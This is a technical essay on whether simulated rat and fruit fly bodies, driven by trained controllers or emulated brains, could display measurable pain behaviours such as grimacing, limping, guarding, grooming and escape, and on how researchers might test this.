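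Rodent faces are harder to simulate in some ways. They are tiny and covered in fur, and the looping whisker muscles don't attach to bone, so a modeler has to simulate the soft pad that holds them. But a face doesn't have to balance or carry weight, so researchers could develop it separately from the body, drive it with the emulated facial motor neurons, and add it to the head afterwards.

Researchers could test a simulated rat face before any brain model existed. They could fit it to photographs of live rats, some of them in pain, and ask trained coders to score the rendered copies without knowing which rats were in pain. If the coders recognized pain in the copies about as often as in the originals, roughly 80% of the time, the face would be good enough to show a grimace. If they did much worse, a relaxed face in a later experiment would be little evidence that the simulated animal was not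 in pain.

### A grimace as evidence

Whether a grimace on a simulated face counted as evidence of pain would depend on how the brain model controlled the face. A program might monitor the emulated brain for activity that accompanies pain in live animals and draw a pained face whenever it found some. That face would only display the program's output, so it would contain no more information than the same output shown as a number. It would probably also be more persuasive than it should be, because people respond strongly to faces.

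A face that moves because emulated motor neurons contract simulated muscles is better evidence. Its grimaces are not scripted, so a grimace shows that the brain model sends the same commands as a live rat's brain does when the rat is hurt. A grimace still would not show that the emulation feels anything.

A simulated face would turn the activity of facial motor neurons into an expression that people already know how to score, although errors in the simulated muscles and skin would also affect the score. A researcher could instead read those neurons directly from the brain model, without building eyelids or fur. But the grimace scales are based on photographs, and no one has established which pattern of motor neuron activity corresponds to a score of 1.5.

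Researchers could adapt the McGill experiments to test whether a simulated grimace has the right causes. They could increase the simulated injury and see whether the score rises, or reproduce morphine's effect on the brain model's neurons and see whether the score falls. They could also silence the emulated rostral anterior insula. In live mice, damage there weakened the grimace but left writhing unchanged, so the simulated face should relax while the commands to the missing abdominal muscles continue. A display that simply responded to activity in the pain nerves would fail this last test, because silencing the insula would not change that activity.

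## Controllers trained to imitate recorded rats

The virtual rodent cannot grimace, but its legs and back can take many of the postures that go with limping, guarding and hunching. Its controller determines whether it takes them. Researchers often train that controller by motion imitation, rewarding a network for reproducing movements recorded from real animals. Aldarondo and colleagues did this for the virtual rodent with a system called MIMIC. Because MIMIC needed a large computing cluster and had not been fully released, Zhang and colleagues built an open-source successor, MIMIC-MJX, which runs on a single graphics processor.

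### From camera recordings to motor commands

Several cameras film a freely moving rat, and software locates 23 points on its body 50 times a second. MIMIC-MJX then estimates the joint angles that would put the model's body in the same posture. Most of the points lie on the rat's surface, but the model bends at joints inside the body, so the program must also estimate the gap between each point and the skeleton. It alternates between solving for the joint angles with the gaps held fixed and solving for the gaps with the angles held fixed.

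The program keeps the model within its joint limits while it does this. If a live rat tucks its paw more deeply than the model's knee can bend, the program returns the closest posture that the knee allows. The mismatch shows up only as a larger distance between the recorded points and the model's.

The next step is to find motor commands that produce those joint angles under simulated gravity. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard, where Aldarondo worked, thinks brains solve this problem too. Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, in which the brain works out the path the arm should follow and translates it into commands. Engineers call this translation inverse dynamics, because it works backward from a desired movement to the forces that would cause it.

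The network that does this for the rat has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the next five time steps of the recorded movement, expressed relative to the simulated rat's current posture, and compresses them into 16 numbers, which Zhang's team calls the "motor intention". The decoder combines these numbers with readings from the body's sensors and sends out 38 motor commands every 10 milliseconds.

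Training runs 4,096 simulated rats at once. Each starts at a random moment in a recorded clip and tries to keep up, and its run ends early if it strays too far from the recording. At every step, the rat earns a reward for each of four things: the position of its trunk, the direction the trunk faces, its joint angles, and the positions of its paws and skull. Each reward has the same form:

r = exp(−error² / 2σ²)

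The error is the distance between the simulated rat and the recorded one, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. A perfect match earns 1. The published settings give a scale of 400 for the position of the trunk. If this is 1/2σ² with distances in meters, σ is about 35 millimeters, and a trunk 35 millimeters out of place earns exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The program subtracts penalties for energy use, large commands and abrupt changes in command. The simulated rat needed about 0.65 billion training steps, or 75 days of simulated movement, to come within 5% of its best score.

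On this reading of the settings, a slight limp has little effect on the reward. A controller that stood up straight while the recorded rat leaned 4 millimeters off a sore hind paw would still get 0.99 for the position of its trunk. Leaving a paw on the floor when the recorded rat held it 14 millimeters up would lower the reward for the paws and skull by about 9%. Training can still correct these errors because they reduce the reward at every step, but getting the large movements right raises it much more.

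Some limps don't affect the reward. When a rat spares a paw by pressing harder with one diagonal pair of legs, the cameras record no difference, and the reward has no term for the load on each foot. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding measured ground forces to the reward, which would make these limps affect it if someone filmed the rats on force plates.

For bodies with muscles, the penalties discourage guarding. The simulated mouse foreleg's reward falls at each step by 0.15 times the sum of its squared commands. Bracing the elbow by holding two opposing muscles at half activation would reduce the reward by 0.15 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.075 per step. This is small compared with the maximum reward of 5, but bracing adds no reward, so training will tend to remove it.

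The finished rat controller followed recordings not used in its training with a median error of about 7 millimeters. It was trained on five-second clips, but about 83% of runs on much longer recordings were still going after two minutes. A run failed when the simulated rat strayed too far from the recording, whether or not it fell. If runs kept failing at the same rate, fewer than one in 200 would last the hour that the Brennan guarding test takes.

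### The comparison with recorded neurons

Aldarondo and colleagues imitated particular rats so that they could compare the network's activity with neural recordings from real rats while the virtual rodent mimicked the same behavior. They looked at the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper brain region that helps control movement. In both, the network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the real rat's movements did.

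If the neurons only tracked where the paws were or how fast the joints turned, measurements of the movement should have predicted their activity at least as well as the network did. The network also has to work out what forces will produce the movement, given each limb's weight and current position. This calculation is called inverse dynamics, and the result is consistent with both regions doing it. The network's activity resembled that of the neurons even though it was trained only to copy movement.

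The network's internal variability also predicted how neural variability differed across behaviors. The team relates this to the control theory principle that a good controller corrects only the errors that matter for the task.

The network is far from an emulated rat brain. It has no counterpart to individual neurons, and it matches only overall patterns of activity in two motor regions. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, do not connect directly to the spinal cord, and signals reach muscles only through the motor neurons there. The comparison leaves out those neurons, the spinal circuits for withdrawal reflexes, and regions such as the insula that may contribute to the unpleasantness of pain. The match is a good reason to trust the network as a stand-in for part of the motor system, which would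 carry out a limp but not trigger it.

### What the recordings leave out

The rat recordings consist of 842 five-second clips, or 70 minutes, of animals walking, rearing and grooming. Harvard Gazette reports that the virtual rat could also imitate behaviors it hadn't been explicitly trained on. To measure how much data this takes, Zhang's team held back 673 clips for testing and trained on increasing numbers of the rest. Most of the improvement came with the first 50 or so clips, about four minutes of behavior. Because the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips, the results show that the controller can handle new examples of healthy behavior. They don't show how it would handle a rat in pain.

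A test of running speed shows the limits more clearly. Zhang and colleagues froze the trained decoder and trained a new network to control it. The new network could move the rat only by sending 16 numbers to the decoder, and it was rewarded for matching a target speed. The rat reached only about 0.6 meters per second, however high the target was. That is roughly two standard deviations above the average recorded speed. A network trained from scratch to command the motors directly reached 2.0 meters per second in the same body, but with a jittery gait unlike a rat's.

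The team found the same pattern when the rat had to climb out of a bumpy bowl. The network with the frozen decoder succeeded, but the one trained from scratch succeeded only after the team replaced the torque motors with motors that move each joint to a commanded angle. With those motors, 97.4% of the frozen decoder's postures were close to a recorded posture, compared with 0.7% for the network trained from scratch.

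Someone who had seen only the first network control the body would have underestimated its top speed by a factor of three. A controller could also hide the body's ability to limp. If the recordings contain no limping, the decoder will probably turn whatever it receives into something close to healthy walking. Of the three conditions for a visible sign, this case meets the one for the body but not the one for the controller. The worm controller has a similar gap, since its training data leave out the sharp bends called omega turns.

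The size of the gap depends on the pain sign. A rat walking in a tight curve presumably takes shorter steps on the inside, so recordings of healthy rats may already contain enough unevenness for a faint limp. They are much less likely to show a rat standing for a minute with one hind paw in the air. Zhang's team also loosened the decoder's constraint on movement by adding noise to its sensor readings during training. The simulated rat then ran faster but less naturally, so a looser decoder might permit a limp that no examiner would recognize as a rat's.

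### Contacts switched off for speed

Every possible contact between two parts of a simulation slows MuJoCo down, so to keep training fast, Zhang and colleagues allow only five, between the floor and each of the rat's four paws and its skull. The rest of the body passes through the floor, and all body parts pass through each other. The researchers argue that this doesn't harm the imitation tasks, but acknowledge that it affects behaviors in which the rat touches itself, such as grooming.

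The simulated rat can bring its snout to its hind paw, which on video may look like licking a sore paw. But the snout would meet no resistance, and the touch sensor in the paw would read zero. An observer could count the lick, but a brain model connected to the sensors would receive no sign of it. If a live rat stops licking partly because of what it feels in the paw, the simulated rat might stop too early or go on too long.

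When a live rat presses its belly to the floor, the floor carries part of its weight. In MIMIC-MJX, the belly sinks through the floor and the paws and skull still carry all the weight, so lying down does not relieve a sore leg. It also means that an examiner can't detect a dragging belly by checking whether the paw forces add up to less than the rat's weight. In the speed task, the program records a fall if the torso drops below 30 millimeters. A rat lying on its belly could easily be that low, so the log could show a fall when the rat was in a posture that would be a crouch in a live animal.

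Switching off contacts can also make a body seem able to adopt pain postures that its solid parts would have blocked. A hind paw drawn up under the torso could pass into the belly, and in the crouch curl the head could pass through the forelegs. Missing contacts could hide other signs, because a simulated filament used to prod the paw would go straight through it. Anyone testing for signs of pain should turn these contacts back on, even though this slows the simulation.

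### Replaying the movements of a rat in pain

Researchers could also use motion imitation to test directly whether a simulated body can show a given sign of pain. They would film rats before and after a painful procedure, fit the model to both sets of recordings, and train a controller to reproduce the recorded movements. They would then score the simulated rat as they would a live one, by measuring the load on each paw or using the Brennan guarding scale.

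The fitting stage uses only the joints, so if the model fits the rat's postures well before the injury but badly afterward, that points to a joint limit or a missing joint in the model. The second stage adds gravity and the motors, and tests whether the simulated rat can hold the posture without falling over. The researchers could also give the new recordings to the existing controller without retraining it, to see how well a network trained on healthy rats can follow a limp.

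*KinTwin* (Cotton, 2025) did something similar with people, training controllers for a simulated human body on 34 hours of recordings from 467 participants. Most of them had impaired movement, for instance after a stroke or because they walked with a prosthetic leg. On 41 people left out of training, the version with torque motors followed the joint angles with an average error of 0.65 degrees. A version with 92 leg muscles had an error of 1.68 degrees and failed more often.

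Cotton's work also points to a problem for the replay test. Some participants leaned on canes, walkers or a therapist, so he let the controller apply a force to the pelvis that came from no muscle or motor. Without this force, the simulated person failed to complete the movement in 61.2% of trials, up from 3.8%, although the controller trained without it was still improving when training stopped. Such a force would spoil a test of guarding, because it could hold up a rat that would otherwise fall over when standing on its three good feet. Researchers should leave it out, or at least report how large it was.

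A successful replay would show that the body can produce the sign. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might have been too short or the reward might not have penalized errors enough. If the controller could follow a rat's recordings from before the injury but not those from afterwards, the body would be a more likely cause.

Fitting error could also hide small signs. In a typical frame, the fitted model misses the recorded points by about 5 millimeters. The table compares this error with the approximate size of each sign in a rat.

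| Sign | Size | Compared with the 5-millimeter error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning off a sore hind paw | 4 mm sideways | Smaller |
| Holding a paw up | 14 mm at the ankle | Almost three times as large |
| Mild hunch (30 degrees) | 4.4 mm at mid-back | Smaller |
| Marked hunch (60 degrees) | 8.7 mm at mid-back | Almost twice as large |
| Bulge in the face | About 0.5 mm | One tenth |
| Muscle guarding | No movement | Invisible |
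| Escape at 0.5 meters per second | 500 mm in one second | 100 times as large |

Researchers may still be able to detect the small signs by averaging over many frames. If the program always places a point slightly too far forward, the error cancels when they compare a rat with itself before the injury. Random errors shrink as more frames are averaged. If these errors were independent from one frame to the next, averaging 100 frames, or two seconds of film, would reduce a 5-millimeter scatter to half a millimeter. Neighboring frames tend to share their errors, so in practice it would take longer. Averaging would work for a rat that leans for minutes at a time, but it would be less useful for the brief, cat-like arch of the back that follows abdominal surgery.

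A shortened step can be detected from its timing. If a hind paw stays down for 200 milliseconds instead of 260, the difference is three frames at 50 frames per second, which is measurable over a few strides.

The main obstacle is that public three-dimensional recordings of the bodies of rodents in pain seem to be rare or missing. *PainSeeker* comes with a free dataset called RatsPain, but it consists of pictures of rats' faces. Other projects train networks to label behavior in video. *Deep Learning‐Based Quantification of Spontaneous Pain Behaviours in Mice* automatically scores spontaneous behavior, which its introduction describes as more relevant to patients because nearly all of them report spontaneous pain, while only 15% to 50% have pain evoked by a stimulus. *Detection of Rat Pain-Related Grooming Behaviors Using Multistream Recurrent Convolutional Networks* detects grooming in day-long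 videos of rats. A label such as "licking" doesn't specify the angle of the knee, so someone would have to film the animals again with several cameras to train a controller.

Researchers might not need to film for long. After an injection of formalin into the paw, rats lick, lift and flinch for 5 to 10 minutes, pause for about 5, and then resume for a second phase of 30 to 40 minutes. If a rat held up its paw for a tenth of a 35-minute second phase, it would provide 210 seconds of guarding, or 42 five-second clips. Zhang's controller gained most of its skill from about as many clips (50), although a controller might need more examples of an unusual posture than of ordinary walking.

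### Copied limps and caused limps

Adding such recordings to the training data would teach a controller to limp, but it would limp whether or not anything hurt. Cotton's simulated people show how convincing this kind of imitation can be. One participant had weakness on the right side after a stroke. The muscle-driven model reproduced the lopsided walk, with muscle activations that differed between the legs in ways that fit the condition, even though the simulation did not include a stroke.

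The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make a related argument about chatbots, which they call the gaming problem. A language model learns from huge amounts of text in which people describe their pain, so if it writes that it is in pain, we would expect that whether or not it feels any. A crab's limp is better evidence of pain because nobody trained the crab on the signs that people look for. Andrews and Birch conclude that researchers need to examine how these systems work inside, rather than rely on their behavior.

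The argument applies fully to a controller trained only on limping rats. It limps before and after the injury, so its limp carries no information about the brain model. The argument is weaker against a controller that was trained on both healthy and limping rats and is controlled by an emulated brain. That controller has copied how to limp, but the brain model still has to trigger the limp at the right time. If the modelers built the brain model from a map of a rat's neurons and never adjusted it to reproduce pain behavior, it has had no chance to learn the signs of pain. If they did adjust it that way, the argument applies again.

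A copied limp can appear by accident even with an independent brain model. Training pushes the decoder's 16 input numbers towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so random inputs from that distribution should produce movements in very roughly the same proportions as the training data. If a fifth of the clips showed limping, the body might limp a fifth of the time even if the brain model sent only noise. Researchers can measure this baseline by feeding the decoder these random inputs and counting the limps, then check whether the emulated brain produces more limping than that after an injury.

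The gaming argument also doesn't show that pain is absent. Some ground-nesting birds drag a wing as if it were broken to lure predators away from their young. Knowing this makes a dragging wing weaker evidence of injury, but the bird may still have a broken one. Similarly, finding that a simulated rat copied its limp removes the limp as evidence of pain but doesn't settle whether the rat feels any.

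A better test is to put the simulated rat in a situation the recordings never covered. If every limping rat in the training data had a sore left hind paw, the researchers could send the harm signal from the right forepaw instead. A copied limp would stay on the left hind leg or vanish, while a limp caused by the signal should move to the right foreleg.

Researchers could also tilt the floor. Suppose the copied limp is the 4-millimeter lean to the right, which on a level floor leaves the sore left hind paw with 40% of the hind-paw load. If the rat's center of mass is 30 millimeters above the floor, a 10-degree tilt down to the left moves it about 5.3 millimeters towards the sore side. A controller that merely repeated the recorded posture would then leave the left paw carrying about 53%. To protect the paw as well as before, the rat would have to lean about 9.3 millimeters to the right. A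 rat that did so would be responding to the load on its paw, provided that the brain model received the paw's sensor readings.

A rat that passed both tests would be showing nocifensive behavior, which an animal can show without feeling pain.

Researchers could avoid much of the problem by never showing the controller a rat in pain. They could teach it uneven gaits from film of healthy rats walking on uneven ground or with a small weight strapped to one leg. If the simulated animal then limped after a simulated injury, the brain model would have determined when it limped and on which leg. The limp might not look much like that of a rat with a sore paw, since a rat with a weighted leg walks unevenly for different reasons. Examiners would therefore do better to score the load on each paw than the look of the gait.

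## NeuroMechFly and other fruit fly bodies

Few of the pain signs that examiners score in rodents apply to a fruit fly. A fly has no flexible spine, and it walks on six legs, so keeping weight off an injured one hinders it less than it would a rat. Researchers have to learn how an emulated fly should respond to harm by observing live insects, which react strongly to some injuries and seem to ignore others.

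### Insects that react to harm

Fruit fly larvae, which are legless, have the most distinctive response, rolling over sideways when something hot touches them. In *painless, a Drosophila Gene Essential for Nociception* (2003), Daniel Tracey and colleagues touched larvae with a probe. The larvae rolled when the probe was hotter than 38 °C, but not when it was unheated. At 46 °C, about 90% of normal larvae responded within 0.4 seconds.

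The team then searched for mutants with a faulty response to heat and named a gene *painless* after the defect they found. At 46 °C, larvae with the mutation took more than three seconds on average to respond. At 53 °C, they responded as quickly as normal larvae, so their muscles and movement circuits worked and the fault lay in detecting the heat. A simulated animal that ignores a mild stimulus needs the same check, because a much stronger stimulus can show whether it is able to make the movement at all.

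Rolling is good evidence of nociception because it looks very different from crawling. *BMP signaling downstream of the Highwire E3 ligase sensitizes nociceptors* describes rolling as a corkscrew turn around the body's long axis that only harmful stimuli trigger. Researchers can also trigger it without harm by activating the larva's harm-sensing neurons with light. *ROS-mediated activation of Drosophila larval nociceptor neurons by UVC irradiation* calls the larva's response to ultraviolet light "writhing", but this is unrelated to the abdominal stretching that pharmacologists count as writhing in mice.

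Adult flies jump when they meet harmful heat, according to the review *Thermosensation and Temperature Preference*. In *TrpA1 Regulates Thermal Nociception in Drosophila*, Neely, Keene and colleagues (2011) used a simpler measure. They sealed adult flies in a chamber, let them rest in the dark for at least half an hour, and floated the chamber on water at 46 °C for four minutes. Flies that stayed on the hot surface became immobile, and the team measured avoidance as the percentage of flies that did not. Flies with the *painless* mutation avoided hot surfaces below 42 °C but not hotter ones.

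The effects of an injury can also last. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization in Drosophila* (2019), Thang Khuong, Greg Neely and colleagues injured the nerve in one leg and let the flies recover. Days later, the flies tried to escape from surfaces of around 38 °C, which uninjured flies mostly tolerated. The team traced this to the death of inhibitory neurons after the injury in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Disrupting inhibition in uninjured flies made them just as sensitive.

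An emulated fly could show this lasting sensitivity only if its model included the nerve cord and allowed neurons there to die or weaken. A modeler could imitate the injury by switching off the inhibitory neurons, then check whether the simulated fly escapes at a lower temperature.

In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues tested whether insects tend a wound. They touched one antenna of some bees with a 65 °C probe, touched one antenna of others with an unheated probe, and left a third group alone. In the first two minutes, bees groomed the heated antenna more than their other one, and more than the bees in the control groups groomed theirs. The unheated probe controlled for grooming caused by touch alone. Caterpillars may do something similar. The review *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* reports that larvae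 of the moth *Manduca sexta* strike with their heads at the site of a sharp pinch and make grooming-like movements toward the wound.

### Insects that carry on

In *Do insects feel pain?* (1984), Craig Eisemann and colleagues said they thought the evidence did not support a pain state in insects. They reported that an insect with a crushed foot keeps pressing it against the ground as hard as before, and that a locust may go on feeding while a mantis eats it. They knew of no insect that limped after a leg injury. According to the mollusc and arthropod review, such reports are one reason many biologists assumed that insects had only rudimentary nociception.

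Gibbons and colleagues object that nobody had tested the claim experimentally before their work on bumblebees. Eisemann's examples are mostly observations without a control group, so they show that some insects ignore some injuries, but not how often. In a 2022 review, Gibbons, Sajedeh Sarlak and Lars Chittka also argued that insect brains may turn nociception down when something else matters more, such as food or a mate. Soldiers sometimes notice a wound only after a battle, and similar suppression could explain why the injured locust kept feeding.

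That explanation fits the crushed foot less well, since an insect walking around a laboratory has no obvious reason to suppress pain. The insect may have few sensors that respond to crushing, or it may gain little from resting a leg because it lives for only weeks and can't regrow one. Either way, an emulated fly that walked normally on a crushed foot might be accurate. Its reactions to heat would be a better test, because live flies reliably show them.

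### NeuroMechFly

Pavan Ramdya's laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, published the first version of NeuroMechFly in 2022. The team embedded an adult female fly in clear resin, because drying bends the legs and dents the exoskeleton, and scanned it with X-rays at a resolution of about 3 micrometers. They divided the scanned surface into 65 segments and connected them with hinges. The model is 2.8 millimeters long and weighs 1 milligram. Its left side is a mirror image of the right, so differences in leg length or weight cannot make the simulated fly limp. Eon Systems attached a brain model to this body in 2026.

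Anatomists had described six degrees of freedom in a fly's leg. When the team replayed recorded walking and grooming using only these six, the simulated legs ended up far from the recorded positions. Adding a seventh, a rotation near the joint between the coxa (the segment closest to the body) and the next segment, reduced the error more than adding a rotation anywhere else.

The first version has almost no joint limits. The team knew of no published ranges for a fly's joints, so they let each one turn from −180 to 180 degrees. The virtual rodent might fail to guard a paw because its knee stops too early, whereas this fly can reach postures that would break a live fly's leg. A posture it adopts in the simulation may therefore be impossible for a real fly.

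In *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (2024), Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues moved the fly to MuJoCo and gave it more senses. Each eye has 721 light-sensing units on a hexagonal grid. Virtual sensors on the antennae and mouthparts measure the strength of each odor at their location. The team also added adhesion, a force that pulls each foot against whatever it touches. The fly slipped on a 30-degree slope without adhesion but could sometimes walk on slopes past vertical with it.

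None of these senses detects heat, which the experiments on adult fruit flies above relied on. MuJoCo does not simulate temperature, but a modeler could add it the way Wang-Chen's team added smell, by assigning a temperature to every point in the arena and reading the value at each foot.

FlyGym, the software library that runs the fly, was completely rewritten in March 2026. According to FlyGym's *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2*, the new version runs about 10 times faster than the old one on an ordinary processor, or twice as fast as real time, and about 300 times faster on a graphics processor, or 60 times real time. It cannot run programs written for the old version and lacks some of its features, which the announcement does not list. It also drops Gymnasium, a standard interface that many reinforcement learning programs expect, because Gymnasium slowed the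 simulation. The developers keep the old version available as a separate package and say that the modeling assumptions have not changed.

The extra speed would help with slow effects like the one Khuong's team found. At twice real time, simulating a week of a fly's life takes three and a half days. The graphics processor probably would not shorten that by another factor of 30, because such figures usually count many flies simulated in parallel. But it could simulate at once the large group of injured and uninjured flies needed to compare escape temperatures.

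### The Janelia fly

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate body, built at the Janelia Research Campus with Google DeepMind and other collaborators. The team took a female fly apart, dissolved the soft tissue, stained the exoskeleton and imaged it in thin optical slices. The model has 67 segments: 48 in the legs, nine along the head, thorax and abdomen, four in the proboscis (the feeding tube), and six for the antennae, wings and halteres (small balancing organs). Every segment except the thorax connects to one parent segment, which gives 66 joints. Many joints turn about two or three axes, so together they have 102 degrees of freedom, and the body has six more for its position and orientation.

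The Janelia team set its joint limits by starting with tight ones and loosening them until the model could match photographs of flies in extreme postures, mostly while grooming. They then fitted the legs to 392 video frames of grooming flies, with median errors below 1% of body length, or about 30 micrometers. The Janelia fly is therefore the better choice for testing whether a fly's joints permit a posture.

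Its actuators are less lifelike. Motors apply torque to the wings and move the other joints towards a commanded angle. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against reading those commands as muscle activity and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques. Zhang and colleagues use the same body with 61 torque actuators. They remove the motors for the wings, antennae and proboscis when they train it to walk, so an examiner could not expect that version to move a hurt antenna.

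The table compares what the fly bodies allow, including a muscle-driven front leg that extends NeuroMechFly.

| Behavior | NeuroMechFly | Janelia fly | Muscle-driven front leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape jump | Legs can push; no jump muscle | Legs can push; wings produce lift | Jump muscle is in another leg |
| Sparing one leg | Joints allow it; the two-number walking command does not | Joints allow it; training data show healthy flies | No contact with the ground |
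| Grooming a hurt antenna | Shown in replay | Within joint limits; simplified contact shapes | Movement without contact |
| Curling the abdomen | Five segments | Seven segments with shared tendons | No abdomen |
| Larval rolling | No | No | No |

### The escape jump

A fly jumps mainly by straightening its middle legs. The Janelia fly has a mass of 0.98 milligrams and a weight of about 9.6 micronewtons. To leave the ground at 0.3 meters per second after its legs have pushed it up by 1 millimeter, it would have to accelerate at 0.3² / (2 × 0.001) = 45 meters per second squared. The two legs would have to push with about 54 micronewtons in total, or 27 each. This is well within the ability of live flies, which can produce around 100 micronewtons at the tip of the tibia, the leg's shin, in fast movements. The push would last about 7 milliseconds. The Janelia walking controller sends a command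 every 2 milliseconds, so it could send three or four during the push.

Adhesion can weaken the jump. Each foot of the Janelia fly can grip with a force of up to one body weight. If the front and hind feet kept gripping at full strength, and their legs did not give way, they would hold the body back with a force of 39 micronewtons. The fly would leave the ground at only about 0.1 meters per second and rise about half a millimeter. On video this would look like a twitch, even though the brain model had sent the command for a full escape. An examiner should check the adhesion commands before concluding that a fly didn't try to escape.

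No published controller covers the whole escape. Takeoff needs the legs and wings together, but Vaxenburg's team trained the walking controller with the wings folded and disabled, and the flight controller with the legs tucked in and frozen. Of the 136 original flight trajectories, 92 show flies dodging an object that seemed to rush towards them, so the flight controller can make evasive turns once the fly is in the air. The team names escape from looming objects as a subject for future work.

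### Walking with a lost or sore leg

Researchers can remove a leg from a simulated fly by deleting it from the model file, and the fly's walk will change whether or not a brain model is attached. Fast-walking insects often stand on three legs at a time, the front and hind legs on one side and the middle leg on the other. If the fly loses its left middle leg, one of these tripods has only its two right legs, and the body tips to the left. The fly can avoid this by walking slowly, which keeps more feet on the ground. The Janelia fly averaged 3.9 feet on the ground at 1 centimeter per second and 3.1 at 4 centimeters per second, close to what real flies do.

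Alexander Isakov and colleagues (2016) filmed live flies after amputating a front leg. The flies turned away from the side of the missing leg at first but walked straight again after some days. Flies with a faulty sense of limb position recovered less well. This looks more like relearning to walk than like pain, because a fly cannot rest an amputated leg. A modeler could test for a rodent-like limp by leaving the leg on, sending the harm signal, and checking whether the fly puts less weight on that foot.

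Adhesion complicates this measurement too. When a standing fly shares its weight equally among six feet, each carries 1.6 micronewtons. MuJoCo adds the adhesion to the contact force, so the measured force on a foot gripping at full strength would be 11.2 micronewtons, seven times its share of the weight. A fly that only relaxed its grip on one foot would appear to be taking weight off that leg. The examiner has to subtract the adhesion to get the load.

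The controllers also limit how the fly could limp. NeuroMechFly's standard walking controller takes two numbers, one for the left legs and one for the right, which set how strongly and how fast the legs step. The fly could therefore slow down or curve in response to a pain signal, but it could not spare just its left middle leg. Wang-Chen's team also made the controller's recorded steps symmetrical between left and right. The controller does lift a leg that seems to be stuck, for example in a gap in the floor, and an observer could easily mistake this for a fly protecting a sore foot.

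The Janelia controller commands each leg separately, but Vaxenburg's team trained it on top-view videos, which don't show how high each foot is. The team therefore gave every swing of a given pair of legs the same arc and held the body's height and tilt constant. If a recorded fly had dragged a foot, this step would have replaced the drag with a normal swing. The trained fly also changes the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies do not do, so the examiner needs a baseline from the uninjured simulation.

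### Grooming as a test of self-contact

A fly has to touch a hurt antenna to tend it, so the simulation must accurately model contact between parts of the same body. The first NeuroMechFly study tried to simulate such contact in healthy flies, using a recording of a tethered fly cleaning its antennae with its front legs, filmed by seven cameras at 100 frames per second. The fly carried a light-sensitive protein in neurons that set off antennal grooming, so researchers could trigger the behavior without harming the antenna.

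The team computed the leg joint angles from the video and had motors move the simulated legs through them. The physics engine then calculated which parts collided and how hard. The forces between legs and antennae reached about three times the fly's weight, or roughly 30 micronewtons. The team could chart when each tibia and each of the five small segments of each foot touched each antenna.

When the team replaced the scanned legs and antennae with plain sticks, the feet no longer touched the antennae, although the joint angles were the same. With the sticks, a brain model that relied on touch would get no signal that the fly had reached its antenna. The Janelia fly also uses simple solids to detect collisions. These follow the body more closely than sticks do, but users should still replay grooming to check that the contacts appear.

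This replay shows that the body can perform the movement, but a brain model has to select it. To repeat the bumblebee experiment, researchers could send a harm signal from one antenna and record how long the feet touch each antenna over two minutes. If the feet touched the left antenna for 24 seconds and the right for 16, the bias towards the left would be (24 − 16) / (24 + 16) = 0.2. They would compare this with the bias in the same fly before the signal, and in a run where the signal was an ordinary touch.

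The antennae also need to move. The first version held them still during the replay, but Wang-Chen's team divided each antenna into three parts that can bend passively or under control. The Janelia recordings are less useful for wounds elsewhere because they show flies grooming only with their front and hind legs. Nobody has checked the model's middle legs against real grooming.

### Curling the abdomen

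Curling the abdomen is the closest a fly can come to hunching its back. *Climbing favours the tripod gait over alternative faster insect gaits* (2017) used a simulated fly whose head, thorax and abdomen form one rigid body, so it could not curl. NeuroMechFly has five abdominal segments, but the team locked them in a natural resting pose for its replays, and a user would have to unlock and drive them to curl the abdomen. The Janelia fly has seven abdominal segments. Tendons move several of its joints together, as in the virtual rodent's back, so the abdomen can only bend in a smooth curve.

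Even a perfect curl would be weak evidence of pain, because females also bend the abdomen down to lay eggs and males bend it to mate, and none of the injury experiments above counted curling. Curling could become useful evidence if someone showed that live flies curl more often after a burn to the abdomen than after a harmless touch.

### Muscles in the front leg

*Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* adds muscles to only one front leg of NeuroMechFly. The model's 15 muscle units represent 12 of the leg's 19 muscle groups. The muscles inside the tibia are missing because the scans captured only part of that segment. The model also lacks the muscle that powers the escape jump, which is in the middle legs.

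In the model, the fly's knee, the joint between femur and tibia, has a flexor and an extensor, so the leg could in principle brace there as a mouse braces a sore ankle. However, the model predicts that a healthy fly also tenses opposing muscles at the same time when it grooms, at a joint higher up the leg, and alternates between them when it walks.

The EPFL team calculated these activations from filmed movements, a method that would tend to hide any bracing, as with the reaching mice. Three patterns of activation accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Driving the leg with those three patterns alone would simplify control, but they come from healthy walking and grooming and might not include one that stiffens a sore joint. The simulation also leaves out contact with the ground and with other body parts, so it can reproduce the movement of grooming but not the leg's contact with the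 antenna.

### Rolling and simulated larvae

A rolling larva bends into a C and turns around its long axis. *Anatomy and Neural Pathways Modulating Distinct Locomotor Behaviors in Drosophila Larva* describes neurons that respond to heat and drive both movements. When researchers activate these neurons and silence a separate group called Goro neurons, the larva bends without rolling.

One way to picture the mechanics is to imagine a flexible tube lying on a table in a C shape. If the muscles around the tube contract in turn, first those on the left, then those on top, then those on the right, the C would point in a new direction at each moment unless the tube turned to keep it flat on the table. The bends at each joint are

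sideways bend = B cos φ, up-and-down bend = B sin φ

where B is the size of the bend and φ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. One cycle of φ turns the body once. A larva 0.8 millimeters thick that did not slip would move sideways by its circumference, about 2.5 millimeters.

An adult fly cannot roll as a larva does, because its thorax is a single rigid segment and its legs and wings would get in the way. The fly also replaces most of its muscles and rebuilds much of its nervous system during metamorphosis, so an accurate emulation of an adult brain should not send the commands for a roll. Being unable to roll is not a flaw in NeuroMechFly or the Janelia fly, and the absence of rolling in an adult simulation is not evidence for or against pain.

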